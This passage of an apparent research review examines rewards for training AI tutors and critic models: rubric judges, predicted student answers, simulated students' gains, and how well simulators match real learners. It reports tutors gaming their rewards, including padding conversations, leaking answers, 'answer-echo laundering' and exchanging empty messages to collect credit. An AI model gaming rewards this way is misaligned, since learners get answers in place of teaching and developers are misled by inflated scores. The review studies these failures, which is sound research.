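Macro F1 is a score out of 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses, and counts rare labels as heavily as common ones. The GPT-4.1 figures come from only 20 comments, on which the two people agreed with each other at κ = 0.76. Petukhova and Kochmar tried several mixtures of training data and reported the best results on the same 414 pairs, so 74% is probably a little high. The general models they tested, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are much less capable than today's.

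A judge model's accuracy depends heavily on how different the comments are. Macina and colleagues trained a reward model that told experts' replies from novices' with 84% accuracy, but Petukhova and Kochmar point out that the novices often wrote little more than "try again". On Petukhova and Kochmar's own pairs, the same model agreed with people 69% of the time. When Chang and colleagues tried it on whole conversations, which it was not designed for, it agreed with teachers 50.7% of the time, about chance level.

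The judge that Chang and colleagues built shows the same pattern within one test. Two experienced teachers compared 300 pairs of conversations and settled their disagreements by discussion. The judge agreed with them on 94.3% of the pairs that differed most in quality, but only 69.3% of the pairs that differed least. Training mostly requires the harder judgements, because eight attempts by one model at the same problem tend to be alike. Overall, the judge agreed with the teachers on 82.0% of pairs, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so this specialised judge may be no better than GPT-5.1, which agreed with them on 78.3%.

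### Higher scores without better teaching

Reinforcement learning at first lengthened PEARL's tutoring conversations from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds per problem, while the judge's average score rose from 81.5 to 88.6 out of 100. More rounds leave more room for questions and prompts to reflect, which earn points. A real student with five problems to finish would have had about 50 extra messages to answer.

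Chang and colleagues fixed this with a small penalty for every turn beyond the shortest completed conversation in the group. A score of 0.7 belongs to the level from 0.6 to 0.8, and the penalty can remove only the part above 0.6. Ten extra turns reduce it to 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.68. If all eight conversations reach the same level, only length separates them, so even this small difference matters. The penalty cut the average from 15.0 rounds to 6.9 while the overall score rose slightly, from 92.1 to 92.9, so most of the extra rounds had not improved the judge's score.

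PEARL's judge also seems to overrate the tutor it was used to train. It scored PEARL above GPT-5.1 (92.9 to 91.8), but an outside judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored GPT-5.1 higher (85.7 to 84.2). Teachers who didn't know which tutor was which also favored GPT-5.1, preferring it in 52% of comparisons and PEARL in 38%.

Still, the training did improve the tutor. Teachers preferred PEARL to the model it started from in 64% of comparisons and preferred the original in 31%. The outside judge also found a large gain. However, it may share some mistakes with PEARL's judge, which learned from about 803,000 examples scored by Gemini 3 Pro, a model from the same family as the outside judge. Adak and colleagues warn more generally that a checker with the same biases as the reward model can miss the faults that training exploits.

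Penalties can backfire too. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, trained a science tutor for Chinese primary-school children with the reward

reward = 0.4 × (rise in thinking level) + 0.4 × (engagement) − 0.2 × (leakage)

A judge rated the thinking level of the child's question and of the tutor's reply on a six-step scale from remembering to creating. Leakage was the share of a question's key terms, such as "photosynthesis", that the tutor used before the child did.

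On 30 test questions, the tutor trained with the leakage penalty leaked a key term in 7 conversations, compared with 4 for a tutor trained without it. It also guided a simulated child to the idea without a leak less often, in 13 conversations compared with 19. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged scientific vocabulary in general, including words the tutor needed for its hints. That is plausible, but a difference of three leaks could easily be chance.

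The other parts of this reward have obvious loopholes. The engagement score is based on features that accompanied follow-up questions in past conversations, such as rhetorical questions, analogies and superlatives. For the shirt question, a tutor could score points with "Imagine the biggest sale in the world! What might happen to the prices?" It could also explain the whole process of photosynthesis without using the word, and the leakage measure would not detect it. Wang and colleagues reported neither trick, but the reward does not discourage either one.

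### Whose approval a rubric measures

For most of these rubrics, experts decided what counts as a good comment. Training on their preferences replaces the learner's approval with the expert's. Experts have advantages as raters because they have watched many students struggle and aren't flattered by compliments to the student. But a teacher who has just read a comment on the shirt question knows no more than the student about how the student will do on next week's coat question.

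Learners and expert reviewers can judge the same tutoring differently, even when teachers play the learners. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), another Google study, educators played students and talked to two models in turn. As students, they ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally for helping them reach their learning goals. Other experts then read the same conversations and consistently ranked Gemini first. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was a poor tutor.

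The LearnLM team found a similar split in a small study of medical education. Eighteen medical students had no clear preference between LearnLM and the Gemini model it came from, while nine doctors who taught medicine preferred LearnLM on all five questions. Nobody tested what the students had learned, so we don't know which group's ratings better reflected learning.

A rubric also reflects which experts a developer asks. Petukhova and Kochmar say that teachers with other philosophies, or students, might rank the criteria differently from their annotators. In *PERSA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for sounding like one professor. On a set of 200 programming exercises, training raised the model's match with the professor's style from 34.8% to as much as 96.2%. Students may well trust comments that sound like their own teacher, but the score measures only the match in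 style, so it would be just as high if the professor's comments taught them nothing.

### Do higher scores predict more learning?

No study seems to have tested whether comments with higher rubric scores lead to more learning. The LearnLM team says it is unclear how well its rubric results translate into learning. In 49 of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues coded, the strongest evidence was of teaching quality. Google has since tried LearnLM in classrooms, but a trial of a whole tutor can't show whether students learn more from its higher-scoring comments.

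The closest work is by Niousha and colleagues, who studied a large introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. An AI tutor commented whenever a student's code failed a test, and students could revise and resubmit as often as they liked. The researchers took 10,235 submissions from two years and scored the comments on eight criteria. They also used GPT-4.1 to judge which sentences in each comment had influenced the student's next version and whether the student had applied them correctly. If a student used three of a comment's four sentences and got two right, the comment scored 75% for use and 67% for success.

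Students used comments that met a criterion more than comments that didn't, but for most criteria they did not apply them more correctly. The main exception was leakage, where students succeeded more often with comments that failed the criterion by revealing the answer. Success averaged 67.8% for these comments and 50.9% for the others in the first year, and 79.4% and 53.0% in the second. Niousha and colleagues think students were copying, so the higher success may not be evidence of understanding.

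Even the link between comments meeting the criteria and students using them may come partly from how use was judged. A comment that locates the mistake refers to a line the student has to change anyway, so the judge may count it as used even if the student never read it. The scores also had little room to vary, since 98.2% of comments in the second year met the criterion of identifying a mistake.

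The rubric did not predict approval either. Students rated about 38% of the comments, and the criteria explained less than 1% of the variation in whether they found a comment helpful. When the researchers controlled for the other criteria and students' use of the comments, comments that identified a mistake were less likely to get a good rating. So the rubric measures something different from approval, but the outcomes show performance rather than learning, because they all come from the same exercise, with the comment still available.

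A developer therefore needs to know both how well a judge's scores correlate with experts' scores and how well experts' scores correlate with learning. Researchers have measured the first correlation several times, but nobody has measured the second. Suppose the first is 0.7 and the second is 0.3, a made-up value. If the judge's errors are unrelated to learning, its scores correlate 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 with learning, roughly the value at which choosing the best of 16 comments was modestly useful.

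A direct test would randomly assign students who made the same mistake to get a comment that meets a criterion or one that doesn't, then give them the coat question a week later. It would need about 1,600 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. That is a lot for one criterion, but a large online platform could manage it. The result could also inform more rewards than test results used directly, because a judge could then apply the criterion to millions of comments. The developer would have to repeat the trial after training, though, in case the model had learned to meet the criterion with comments like the fourth reply.

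## Training experiments that reward predicted or simulated student success

A developer can also score feedback by what the student does after reading it, such as whether they get the right answer on the second attempt. Training needs far more attempts than any class could supply, so researchers have used a model to predict a student's next answer or to simulate the student.

### Predicting the next answer

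In *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) trained a small maths tutor on such predictions. They started with MathDial, a collection of conversations in which crowd workers tutor a simulated student. For each tutor turn, they gathered four candidate messages, one each from the human tutor, GPT-4o and two small Llama models.

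Each candidate received two scores. The first, *y*, is the probability that the student's next answer will be correct, according to a model called LLMKT. The second, *r*, is GPT-4o's overall mark on a teaching rubric, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A weight, *λ*, combines them:

$$s = \lambda y + (1 - \lambda) r$$

The weight *λ* sets the balance between the rubric and predicted success, from 0 (only the rubric counts) to 1 (only predicted success counts). Scarlatos and colleagues mostly used 0.5. Two candidates became a preference pair if their combined scores differed by more than 0.1, because smaller differences were too noisy to use. The researchers first taught Llama 3.1 8B to imitate GPT-4o's messages, then trained it with DPO on 9,662 of these pairs.

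In one test conversation, a trader buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen, and the student has forgotten to subtract the cost. The human tutor mentioned the cost and told the student to try again. GPT-4o worked out the profit on a half dozen and asked for the total. The trained tutor asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?" LLMKT predicted a 0.33 chance of a correct reply to the human tutor, 0.59 to GPT-4o and 0.84 to the trained tutor. GPT-4o's message and the trained tutor's both got 10 out of 10 on the rubric, so their combined scores would be 0.795 and 0.92, with the whole difference due to the trained tutor's easier question.

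Scarlatos and colleagues found that the trained tutor raised predicted student success mainly by asking for concrete, manageable steps. A stuck student may well need a smaller step, but a tutor can also raise the prediction by doing the hard part itself. For the shirt question, compare "What is 10% of £32?" with the pointer, which asks what the shirt cost just before the second cut. Suppose the 10% question has a predicted success of 0.95 and a rubric score of 0.9, and the pointer has 0.6 and 1. With *λ* = 0.5, the 10% question gets a reward of 0.925 and the pointer gets 0.80. But a student can answer £3.20 without deciding which price the 10% comes off, which is where they originally went wrong.

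Across the test conversations, the trained tutor had much the highest predicted success and almost matched GPT-4o on the rubric:

| Who wrote the message | Predicted success | Rubric score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B imitating GPT-4o | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

### One predictor for training and testing

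LLMKT was used both to help choose the training pairs and to produce the test results. The rise from 0.47 to 0.65 therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but not whether students would answer more questions correctly. If LLMKT overrates some kind of message, training will produce more of that kind, and the error will appear as an improvement in the test results. GPT-4o's rubric marks have the same weakness, since GPT-4o scored the messages in both training and testing.

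LLMKT is fairly accurate on ordinary conversations. Given one correct and one incorrect student reply from MathDial, it assigns the higher probability to the correct one about 76% of the time. But human tutors wrote the messages in that test. The trained tutor writes messages that LLMKT favours, and LLMKT's errors on those are more likely to overestimate student success. GPT-3.5 also played the students in MathDial, so LLMKT's accuracy there is weak evidence of how well it predicts children's answers.

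As a separate check, two university students looked at 50 points in ten conversations and ranked messages from the human tutors, GPT-4o and the trained tutor by how likely each was to get a correct reply. The trained tutor's average rank was 1.75, against about 2.1 for each of the others, a statistically significant difference. However, the two students' rankings hardly agreed, with a Kendall's tau of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. LLMKT agreed with them about as poorly, at 0.08. An average can reveal a real tendency even when individual judgements are noisy, but these were still guesses about what a student would do. Scarlatos and colleagues name the lack of real students as their study's most significant limitation.

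### Rewarding a whole conversation

A message can lead to a correct reply and still leave the student unable to finish the problem. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, therefore waited until the end of the conversation. Their tutor was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and Llama 3.1 8B played a student who could solve about 25% of the problems alone. Training worked as follows:

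1. The tutor and student have eight separate conversations about the same problem, each with up to 16 turns.
2. After each conversation, the student writes eight solutions. The share that are correct is *r*ₛₒₗ.
3. A judge model checks the conversation four times, twice for answer leakage and twice for the tutor's style. If it accepts the conversation every time, *r*ₚₑd is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. GRPO trains the tutor on the rewards from the eight conversations.

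The reward is

$$\text{reward} = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\lambda$$

In this formula, *λ* is a penalty subtracted from the success score of any conversation the judge rejects. Accepted conversations keep their full score.

Suppose a student gets 7 of 8 solutions right after a conversation that leaks the answer, and 5 of 8 right after one that guides the student. The rewards are 0.875 − *λ* and 0.625, so the guiding conversation gets the higher reward only if *λ* is greater than 0.25. If the student instead got 8 right after the leak and 3 after the guidance, *λ* would have to exceed 0.625. When *λ* is above 1, any accepted conversation gets a higher reward than any rejected one, however well the student does.

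Even a large penalty can fail if all eight conversations in a group leak. GRPO compares each conversation with the group's average, so when they all lose *λ*, the penalty cancels out and training favours whichever leak produced the most correct solutions. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tested a stricter version that gives every rejected conversation the same negative reward, so the tutor would learn nothing from a group of eight leaks.

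Eight solutions are also a noisy measure. A student with a 75% chance of success on each would get 5 or fewer right about 32% of the time and 7 or 8 right about 37% of the time, so the two conversations in the example could easily have been equally useful.

### The trade-off between success and leakage

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained tutors with different penalties and tested them on 500 new problems, using a judge from another model family to detect leaked solutions. The table shows how many percentage points the student's success rate rose after a conversation and how often the tutor leaked the solution.

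| Tutor | Rise in success | Conversations with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with *λ* = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| *λ* = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| *λ* = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| *λ* = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| *λ* = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| *λ* = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

With no penalty for leaks, training the tutor on student success tripled the rate of leaks. The student solved about 60% of the problems, close to the 66% that the tutor could solve alone. That is roughly the result to expect from a tutor that dictates its own solutions, because it can give the student only the answers it can find itself.

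Much of the leaking contributed little to success. A penalty of 0.5 cut leaks by 64 points and the gain in success by only about 5. Higher penalties gave uneven results. The tutor with *λ* = 1 leaked more often than the one with *λ* = 0.75, and the one with *λ* = 1.25 did better on success than either. Differences between training runs may explain this, so the table is better evidence of a general trade-off than of which penalty is best.

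The success term was still needed, because training a tutor only to satisfy the judge taught it to avoid giving answers but not much about how to help. That tutor leaked answers in 3.4% of conversations and raised success by just 7.6 points.

The results also depend on what the judge counts as a leak. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present one conversation with the *λ* = 0.75 tutor as an example of good guidance. In the problem, someone who meant to square a number presses the square root key instead, and the calculator shows 9. The tutor helps the student find that the original number was 81, then says that the correct answer would have been 81, adds "we're not giving the answer away", and asks for the answer. The student repeats the tutor's answer, which is wrong because 81 squared is 6,561.

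The same trade-off appears outside tutoring. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) describes a model that rewrites questions so that another model can solve them. The rewriting model's reward is 1 for a correct solution, minus a penalty if the new wording gives the answer away. To detect this, the method compares how predictable the correct answer is after the original question and after the rewritten one, without asking a judge. It applies the penalty if predictability rises by more than a set ratio. This would catch a hint that contains "£28.80", but a good hint also makes the correct answer more predictable, so the developer still has to decide how much help to allow.

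### Why this success is not yet learning

The student in these experiments still has access to the entire conversation when it writes its final solutions, so the experiments measure performance with help available. In the Turkish school experiment, both AI tools raised that kind of performance without improving exam results.

The conversation makes no lasting change to the simulated student. Llama's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay the same throughout. If the researchers delete the conversation and ask again, the success rate returns to its starting level. People can forget too, but they can also remember an idea, practise it and use it in a different problem next month. A frozen model can't do any of that, so a tutor can't earn a reward for this kind of lasting learning.

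Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed test on transfer would be the true measure of learning, and that nobody had validated their tutor with real students. Their method is cheap by comparison, at about $400 per training run. A reward that compares conversations by their immediate effect on a model could still pick out clear explanations, but it can't favour the ones people remember.

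A developer can build a simulated student whose knowledge does change. Chang and colleagues trained PEARL with a simulated student that has a record of which pieces of knowledge it has mastered, such as how to find 10% of a number, and which ones depend on others. The simulation updates this record after each exchange, but the updates follow its own assumptions about what a message teaches. The reward also came from a judge, not from testing the student. An outside judge's score for how well PEARL controlled leaks rose from 41.1 to 76.5 out of 100, which shows that the tutor gave away less but doesn't show whether anyone learned more.

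### Hiding the tutor's words

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test. After the conversation, their simulated student gets a new problem with the same structure but different numbers or a different story, much as the coat question differs from the shirt question. Before the student starts, the researchers replace everything the tutor wrote with "(hidden)". The student can still see its own messages, so it keeps "the second cut comes off £32" if it wrote that line, but it loses any solution that only the tutor wrote out.

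Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the new problems, and the researchers used 8,671 pairs of old and new problems. The student attempts each new problem 16 times before any tutoring and 16 times afterwards. If the success rate rises from *p* to *q*, the gain is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{q - p}{1 - p}$$

A rise from 25% to 43%, for example, gives 0.18 ÷ 0.75 = 0.24, or about a quarter of the possible improvement. If the rate falls, the gain is *q* − *p*.

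The tutor earns this gain only if a judge model finds that everything the tutor said was correct and that it didn't hand over the solution. A conversation that fails either check gets a reward of −0.2, whatever the student's result, so the developer doesn't have to balance a penalty against student success. Unusually long messages and long hidden reasoning also reduce a positive reward.

Macina and colleagues then trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter tutor that each lacked one of these features. The last column of the table shows how often a separate reward model scored the tutor's message higher than a human teacher's.

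| Version | Gain on the new problem | Solution handed over | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No checks by the judge | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Test on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The gains are nearly identical, although one tutor handed over the solution twice as often as another. (The 13% is unreliable because that tutor often ran out of space and sent nothing.) Hiding the tutor's words and changing the problem had removed the advantage of giving the answer, but the simulated student did about as well whether it had worked out the method or copied it. Training therefore didn't favor guidance until the judge penalized handing over the solution. One of the other tutors gave away the solution in 98% of conversations and still produced a gain of 0.19, which shows how little the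 measure depends on teaching.

This is a serious problem for using simulated gains as a reward. The best evidence that the full method teaches better comes from a reward model that compares the tutor's messages and doesn't assess the student. That model, from *MathTutorBench*, matched people's judgements far less often when the messages were closer in quality. Macina and colleagues also trained each version only once, so some of the differences in the last two columns may be chance.

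Comparisons with earlier work depend on how each study defines leakage, which is when the tutor gives away the solution. When Macina and colleagues tested the tutor from the 2025 study with their stricter judge, they found leakage in 83% of conversations. The same judge found a rate of 93% for the model that tutor was trained from, which the original study had put at 29.3%. The stricter judge counts it as leakage if the tutor names the key method before the student has tried anything, or asks a question that already contains the key step. It could therefore flag a question like "What is 10% of £32?", which a check for the final answer might miss.

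### What the tutor learned to do

Hiding the tutor's words created a new loophole. During development, some tutors told the student the answer and asked them to repeat it, so that it stayed visible in the student's message. Macina and colleagues call this "answer-echo laundering". Other tutors exchanged empty messages and collected the reward for progress the student made alone. To look for these tricks, the researchers read conversations and had another judge estimate how much independent work the student had done. The final check on correctness also rejects conversations in which the tutor asks the student to repeat its words.

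The largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, changed its teaching in ways that were not explicitly rewarded. Requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its teaching moves, guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%, and explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. The tutor probably learned to get the student to write out their reasoning because only the student's own words were kept for the test.

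But the tutor stopped asking students to work independently. The rate of that move fell to 0% because its benefits appear over several problems, and each conversation covered only one. Good tutors reduce their help as a student improves, so that the student can learn to manage without them. Rewarding a tutor after each problem gives it no incentive to do this, even if the reward is called a learning gain. Encouragement also did not affect the reward, and it made up only about 2% of the tutor's moves.

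A separate benchmark with a different simulated student gives a fairer test of the training's value. On its scale from 0 to 1, training raised the tutor's score from 0.60 to 0.96 for breaking problems into supported steps and from 0.31 to 0.44 for demanding careful reasoning. But Claude Opus 4.8 went from 0.48 to 0.92 on careful reasoning when the researchers included the benchmark's criteria in its instructions. With the same instructions, the trained tutor reached 0.67. If a developer already knows which teaching moves they want, asking a strong model for them may work better than training a tutor on a simulated student's gains.

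### Sharing credit between messages

A reward at the end of a conversation also doesn't show which messages contributed to it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues gave every message equal credit. Suppose the tutor misreads the student's mistake in its second message and recovers in its fourth, and the student then gets 7 of 8 solutions right. If that beats the group's average, training makes both messages more likely. Over thousands of conversations, such misreadings should appear more often in unsuccessful ones, so the errors in credit tend to cancel out, but training needs more conversations to learn the same thing.

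Scoring each message by the student's next answer, as Scarlatos and colleagues did, avoids the problem but favours questions that students can answer right away. A question that makes a student think for three turns before they understand gets a low score because the next answer is probably wrong, while an easy sum such as 10% of £32 gets credit immediately.

*Sherpa* (2026) falls between these two. It rewards the whole conversation by the simulated student's success with tutoring minus its success without it. It then compares each message with messages at the same point in other conversations about the problem. For example, if four conversations reach the third turn and earn final rewards of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the last three average 0.17. The third message in the first conversation gets credit for the difference of 0.33, before a further adjustment for scale. *Sherpa* separately handles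 messages that fail checks on guidance or on adapting to the student. When only one conversation reaches a given turn, its message has no comparison and gets no credit from the outcome. Long conversations may also involve students who struggled more, so the comparison becomes less reliable at later turns.

Adak and colleagues describe another method, from work by Shi and colleagues, that simulates how the conversation might continue after a message and checks how often it ends well. This comes closest to measuring what one message contributes. But simulating eight continuations after each of eight tutor messages would add 64 partial conversations for every original one, which is only possible with simulated students.

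Much feedback avoids this problem because it consists of one comment, as when a reviewer comments on a program and the programmer then revises it. The comment is the only message to reward, though the result still depends on how well the programmer uses it.

### Comments that improve another model's work

Critic models are language models trained to comment on work, usually another model's. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains one to comment on computer programs. A fixed model writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the fixed model revises it. The critic's reward is 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't, so nobody has to define a good comment.

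The table shows the share of problems solved on CodeContests, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The untrained critic is Qwen2.5-Coder, the model the trained critic started from.

| Comments | Qwen2.5-Coder revises | GPT-4o revises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | 20.61% |
| One round, untrained critic | 8.36% | 20.24% |
| One round, trained critic | 11.76% | 23.03% |
| Five rounds, untrained critic | 9.21% | 19.52% |
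| Five rounds, trained critic | 16.24% | 25.45% |

These results are stronger evidence than a predictor's score because the tests run the actual programs. The critic also helped GPT-4o, a reviser it had never trained with, but not on every benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o solved 33.39% of problems after the trained critic's comments and 35.36% after the untrained critic's. A critic can evidently learn to write comments that help one reviser on one kind of task but not other revisers on other tasks.

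The reward also didn't penalize slow programs that finished within the time limit. When Qwen2.5-Coder revised its programs for LiveCodeBench, the share that ran out of time rose from 10.54% to 16.61%, even though more programs passed overall.

The reward is also noisy, because a reviser may by chance ignore a good comment or fix a program after a useless one. Xie and colleagues found that training was unstable when another network predicted the value of each comment, so they instead used GRPO, which compares several comments on the same program.

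### When the first answer was already right

A comment can also spoil good work. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that rewarding a critic only through the reviser's answers made it either too cautious or too aggressive, depending on the formula. They compared formulas that included these two:

- **Final answer:** 1 if the revised answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong.
- **Correction:** 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

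Suppose half of a class has the right answer. A critic that finds fault with everyone leads 30% of the students who were wrong to correct their answers, but leads 40% of those who were right to switch to a wrong one. This leaves 45% of the class right, compared with 50% if the critic had told everyone to leave their work alone. The final-answer formula therefore gives the higher score to leaving all work alone, even though this doesn't help the students who were wrong. The correction formula gives 1 point for each corrected answer and 0.2 for each right answer kept. Finding fault with everyone scores 0.15 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.21 per student and leaving all work alone scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so this formula gives the higher score to the critic that lowers the share of right answers.

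Neither formula directly rewards the critic for judging correctly whether the work is right. Xi and colleagues therefore rewarded correct judgement of the original answer first, then added the reward for the revised answer while keeping some of the first reward. For a 7-billion-parameter model, their method improved accuracy by about 9 points on the kinds of task it trained on and 5.7 points on others. *RefCritic* (2025) also combines a reward for accurate judgement with one for better revisions, and its critic could often find the step containing an error without being trained on labels for individual steps.

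A final score doesn't show whether a comment changed the recipient's answer. If the right answer is £28.80, a student who had it from the start and a student who first wrote £28 can finish with the same score, but the comment can have corrected only the second student's work. *ReCrit* (2026) trains the model that receives criticism by scoring the change from its first answer to its second, so giving up a correct answer under pressure counts differently from failing a problem that was too hard. A developer who rewards comments to students would also need to record each student's first attempt. Otherwise, the reward would treat a student who was talked out of the right answer the same as one who never had it.

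### What a better revision reveals

A successful revision shows that a comment contained something the reviser could use. That may be all that matters to a programmer who just needs working code, but it is a poor guide to learning, as the critic experiments show. In the study by Xie and colleagues, the reviser, Qwen2.5-Coder, was fixed, so it could not learn from the comments it received. After the critic trained on 18,820 problems, the reviser was exactly as good at writing programs alone as it was before.

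A human reviser might have learned a lot from so many comments, or very little. Studies of automated writing feedback suggest the latter, since its benefits carry over poorly to new writing. To find out, a developer would have to compare the first drafts of later programs, before they receive any comments.

The reward could still improve if the reviser were more like a real learner. A strong model can turn a vague or technical comment into a good revision, while a beginner may need a much plainer one. *StudentSim* (2026) tests this idea with chess. A simulated student reads a tutor's advice and revises its move, and the tutor's reward depends on how good the new move is. One tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student, and another trained with a model that had learned to behave like real players. *StudentSim* reports that the second tutor was better. But that tutor's reward also included two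 extra scores for its explanation, so the more realistic student may not explain all of the difference. The comparison was based on how eight people rated the advice for accuracy, guidance and personalisation, not on whether their own chess improved.

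## Tests of whether simulated students respond as real ones do

A tutor trained on a simulated student's success learns to write comments that work for the simulated student. Those comments will work for real learners only if the simulated student makes the same mistakes they do and changes in the same way after getting help.

### Mistakes, and changes after help

A simulator can match real students' mistakes without matching their reactions to help, or the reverse. On the shirt question, a model might write £28 and explain it as a confused student would, then switch to £28.80 as soon as anyone objects. Adak and colleagues call a match in mistakes behavioural fidelity and a match in reactions to help interventional fidelity. They also want the simulated student's ability and history to match those of the learner it represents. They argue that researchers should test a simulator for the job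 it will do, since one that can rank questions by difficulty may be useless for testing a tutor that teaches by asking questions.

For training a tutor, the most important thing to simulate is how students react to help, but the predictions need not be exact. Suppose the pointer raises real students' scores on the coat question by 20 points and the full solution raises them by 10. A simulator that predicts gains of 40 and 30 exaggerates both effects but still ranks the pointer higher, and methods such as GRPO use only the differences in reward within a group. A simulator that predicts 40 and 45 makes the same error on the pointer, but it would train the tutor to give full solutions.

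Adak and colleagues list several common faults in simulated students, including pretended confusion, knowledge the student shouldn't have, and unrealistically fast learning. All of them make the tutor look better than it is, because they make the student easier to teach or reward whatever the simulator happens to favour.

### Simulated replies compared with real ones

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared simulated students with real ones in about 1,900 online conversations. In each, a trained tutor helped a middle-school student with a multiple-choice maths problem. (Scarlatos also led the earlier work that trained a tutor on predicted answers.) At each point in a conversation, a model read everything so far and wrote the student's next reply. The researchers then compared it with what the student had actually written, using seven measures:

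- whether it was the same kind of reply, such as an answer or a request for information
- whether both replies were right or both wrong
- whether it contained the same error, when the real student had made one
- how similarly the two replies changed an estimate of the student's skills
- how similar they were in meaning
- how much their wording overlapped
- how likely the tutor's real next message would have been after the simulated reply

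The table gives results for three of the simulated students. The first is GPT-4.1 with simple instructions to act like a student. The second is GPT-4.1 with a summary of the real student's behaviour in that same conversation, which reveals some of what it is meant to reproduce. The third is Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, trained first on real students' replies and then with DPO on the seven measures.

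| Measure | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 with cheat sheet | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of reply | 50% | 51% | 68% |
| Both right or both wrong | 59% | 68% | 58% |
| Same error | 2% | 19% | 5% |
| Overlap in wording (0 to 1) | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher than the trained model at matching students' right and wrong answers, but only because it was usually right and so were most of the students. Models that relied on instructions also wrote too much and too neatly. When a tutor asked whether a student was happy to enter their answer, the student wrote "yes", while one model thanked the tutor and named the option it would enter. The trained models wrote more like students, but their replies varied too little from one student to another.

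None of the methods was good at reproducing errors. Without the cheat sheet, the best method made the same error as the student 8% of the time. Three people with maths teaching experience checked a sample of replies and found much the same pattern. The figure is less bad than it sounds, because a student might make a different mistake on another day, and nobody knows how well a perfect simulator could do. A tutor in training may also need only a realistic mixture of mistakes, rather than a particular child's next mistake, but a simulated student that is right too often doesn't provide that mixture.

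This comparison provides little evidence about reactions to help, because each simulated reply followed the message the tutor had actually sent. There was no way to check how the student would have replied to a different message.

### Students who are too easy to teach

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, did vary the message. They told a model to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer, and then gave it one of three comments. For the shirt question, the comments might be:

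- **Aimed at the mistake:** "The second cut comes off the price after the first one."
- **Aimed at a different mistake:** "To find 10% of a number, divide it by 10, not by 100."
- **Generic:** "That's not right. Try again."

A student who takes both cuts off £40 should find the first comment much more useful than the others. Do and colleagues measured this with a selective flip score:

$$\text{score} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

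*F* is the share of answers the simulated student corrects after a targeted (*T*), misdirected (*M*) or generic (*G*) comment. A score of 1 means only the targeted comment works, and 0 means it works no better than the average of the other two.

All seven models scored close to 0. These are the shares of answers that four of them corrected on a set of arithmetic problems:

| Model | Targeted | Misdirected | Generic |
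|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% |

Models that were better at the problems were generally worse at playing the student, because they treated any objection as a cue to solve the problem properly. Instructions to consider whether the comment was relevant made little difference. Do and colleagues did not tell the models which misconception lay behind the wrong answer. But when they had the models explain the wrong answer first, the stronger ones often described the right misconception and still abandoned it.

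A simulator like this gives a tutor almost no reason to diagnose a student's mistakes. One of the other models, a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering, corrected 96% of its answers after a targeted comment and 95% after a generic one. Detecting a difference that small with 80% power would take about 6,700 simulated answers to each comment. The tutoring experiments described earlier used eight or sixteen answers per comment.

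Training made the models more selective. Do and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write examples in which students corrected themselves only after targeted comments. Training on these examples raised Qwen3-4B's score by 0.56 on the arithmetic problems and 0.25 on a set of real multiple-choice questions. However, the examples follow the researchers' idea of how a student should react, and no real students took part. A simulated student that never improves after "Try again" could be as unrealistic as one that always does, because real students sometimes find a mistake once they know it is there. The meta-analysis of digital feedback described earlier found that even marking answers right or wrong was better than giving no feedback.

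Another approach is to remove knowledge from a model instead of asking the model to hide it. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) tries this for software in which people learn by teaching an artificial pupil. If the pupil starts with too much knowledge, people may stop explaining and accept its answers instead.

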